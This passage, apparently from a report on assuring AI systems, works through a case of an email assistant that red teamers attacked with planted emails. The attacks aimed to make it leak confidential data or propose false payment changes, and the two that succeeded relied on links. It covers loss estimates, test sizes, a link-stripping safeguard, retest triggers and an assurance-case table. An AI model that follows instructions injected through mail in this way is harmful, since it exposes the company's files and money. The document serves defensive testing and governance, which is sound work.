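| Propose a false payment change | 0 of 200 | 50 | $8,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Extract confidential data | 2 of 200 | 20 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $31,000 |

At the measured rates, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, within the committee's limit of $14,000. At the upper limits of both rates (1.5% for payments and 3.1% for data), it is $37,000. This second figure is deliberately cautious, since both rates are unlikely to be that high at once.

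The number of campaigns is the weakest input. Testing has narrowed the estimated success rate for data theft to about 3% or less, and more testing would narrow it further. But if attackers launched 700 campaigns a year instead of 70, in the same proportions, the expected loss at the measured rates would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and no test of the assistant would detect the increase. The company's own records help only a little, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

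The number of campaigns also depends on the success rate, although the multiplication treats them as independent. Criminals who find an email that works will send it again and may sell it to others. An estimate of attacks based on a quiet year could therefore be far too low soon after someone discovers a weakness.

The company could handle this by giving a range for the number of campaigns, along with a best estimate and its reasons. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), estimators do the same for an attacker's chance of success. With a range of 7 to 700 campaigns, the expected loss at the measured rates is $1,000 to $100,000.

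In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer wants to stop novices from using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. Red teamers record how long they need to get each harmful request past the safeguards. The developer combines these times with an estimate of how long novices would keep trying, calculates the resulting risk and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The method makes good use of red-team results, but the estimate of novices' persistence depends on expert judgement, so attackers' behaviour remains a major source of uncertainty.

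Expected financial loss also leaves out how much the company would know after an attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes this in its risk score as observability, meaning whether an organisation can reconstruct what happened. Two companies can have the same expected loss even if one of them could never find out which files an attacker took.

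### What the committee can do

The committee could order more tests. A new test of 628 goals could support the claim if no more than two attacks succeeded, but if the true rate is 0.5%, the assistant would have only a 39% chance of passing. The company would need about 1,940 goals, with up to 12 successful attacks allowed, to raise that chance above 80%. Adding 228 goals to the existing 400 would require fewer new tests, but it would give the assistant a second chance to pass that was not in the original plan.

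A tighter safeguard may make the product safer and reduce the testing needed. Both successful attacks used a link, so the company could add a fixed rule, outside the model, that removes links from answers based on mail from strangers. If this reduced the true rate of successful attacks to 0.1%, the assistant would have a 97% chance of passing the 628-goal test. The company would have to start again with new goals, because the 400 old results come from a version without the rule.

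The company could also weaken its claim to "fewer than 2% of goals", which the data support, but at 2% the expected loss could reach $28,000 a year, twice what the committee agreed to accept. This is honest only if the committee knowingly accepts that loss and the file still shows that the original claim failed. Limiting the original claim to payments would not make it pass, because zero successes in 200 goals still gives an upper limit of 1.5%.

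Finally, the committee could refuse to release the assistant, or release it without access to confidential files. Refusing to release it makes most sense if a single successful attack would be intolerable, because no practical amount of testing could provide enough reassurance.

In this case the tighter safeguard looks best, because the two successful attacks share a cause that a simple rule can remove. The committee withholds approval of version 3.2 for general use. While the company builds and tests version 3.3, the committee allows a small group to use the assistant to summarise mail, without access to confidential files.

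For the **sign-off**, the test leader signs for the accuracy of the results, a reviewer from outside the product team signs for the judge check, and the executive who would answer for a loss signs to accept the remaining risk. The company records who chose and paid the reviewer, and any disagreement. A signature means little if the person could not have refused, and one of Owotogbe and colleagues' respondents warned against "rubber-stamping" by human reviewers.

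The **retest triggers** are:

- a change to the model, system prompt, filters, tools or permissions
- a new kind of input, such as calendar invitations
- a successful attack on this assistant, or a newly published method that could work on it
- more than 70 detected campaigns in a year, which would also require a new loss calculation
- six months without a test

Changing the colour of a button would not require a retest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If the company followed this advice, approval would end as soon as someone connected the calendar, even if nobody had discussed the change.

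### How an assurance case connects the parts

An assurance case, like a safety case, is a structured argument for why the evidence supports a claim. Its author divides the main claim into smaller, checkable ones, attaches evidence to each and explains why together they are enough to support the main claim. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer argues that the harmful requests represent what real users would ask, that the red team is more capable than a typical novice, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The developer also has to show that it can correct a growing risk before it reaches the limit.

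The email assistant's case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the version that the testers attacked | Matching fingerprints of the company's files | A change to the provider's model |
| The list covers what attackers want | Past incidents, and reviews by finance and security staff | An attack with a goal missing from the list |
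| The test attackers are at least as capable as likely outsiders | The automated attacker's results on the older, weaker version, and the specialist's report | A new method that neither of them tried |
| The count of successes is correct | Two people's review of every attempt | Actions missing from the logs |
| The success rate is below 1% | Two successes in 400 goals | The upper limit of 1.6% |
| The company will notice important changes | Retest triggers, each with a named person responsible | A change that nobody reports |

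The argument is that if capable attackers, pursuing realistic goals against the version in use, succeed less than 1% of the time, outsiders will probably do no better. It holds only if all six lines hold, and here the fifth fails, however good the evidence for the others. Even if more tests fixed the fifth line, the second and third would still depend largely on judgement, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on those two.

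### Whether a tidy file gives false comfort

A well-organised file can persuade people that a system is safe when it shows only that someone filled in every heading. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and Madhavan and colleagues make a similar criticism of compliance in general. The email assistant's file could be complete and accurate while an attacker got in through a shared document that nobody had thought to include in the threat model. A precise figure like "1.6%" adds to the danger because it looks scientific but applies only to a list of goals that the company wrote itself.

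This objection is right about what a file can prove, but the alternative is usually a summary with less information. The company could have told its committee that the assistant blocked 99.5% of attacks, which is true of the tested goals and sounds excellent. Because the company had fixed the claim and criterion beforehand, the same result led the committee to withhold approval. A file is most useful when it makes an unwelcome conclusion hard to avoid, so an auditor should be suspicious of a company whose files have never led to a delay, a restriction or a failed claim.

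The company can also pay someone to attack the argument. This person might spend two days looking for a goal missing from the list, a way into the system that the threat model omits, or a successful attack that the judge would miss. They should not have helped write the file, and their findings should go directly to the committee.

This documentation may not be worth the effort. A small company could spend months documenting an assistant that would be much safer if it couldn't send anything outside the company. If a fixed restriction like that has little downside and removes most of the possible harm, the company should apply it first and then write a shorter file about the remaining risks.
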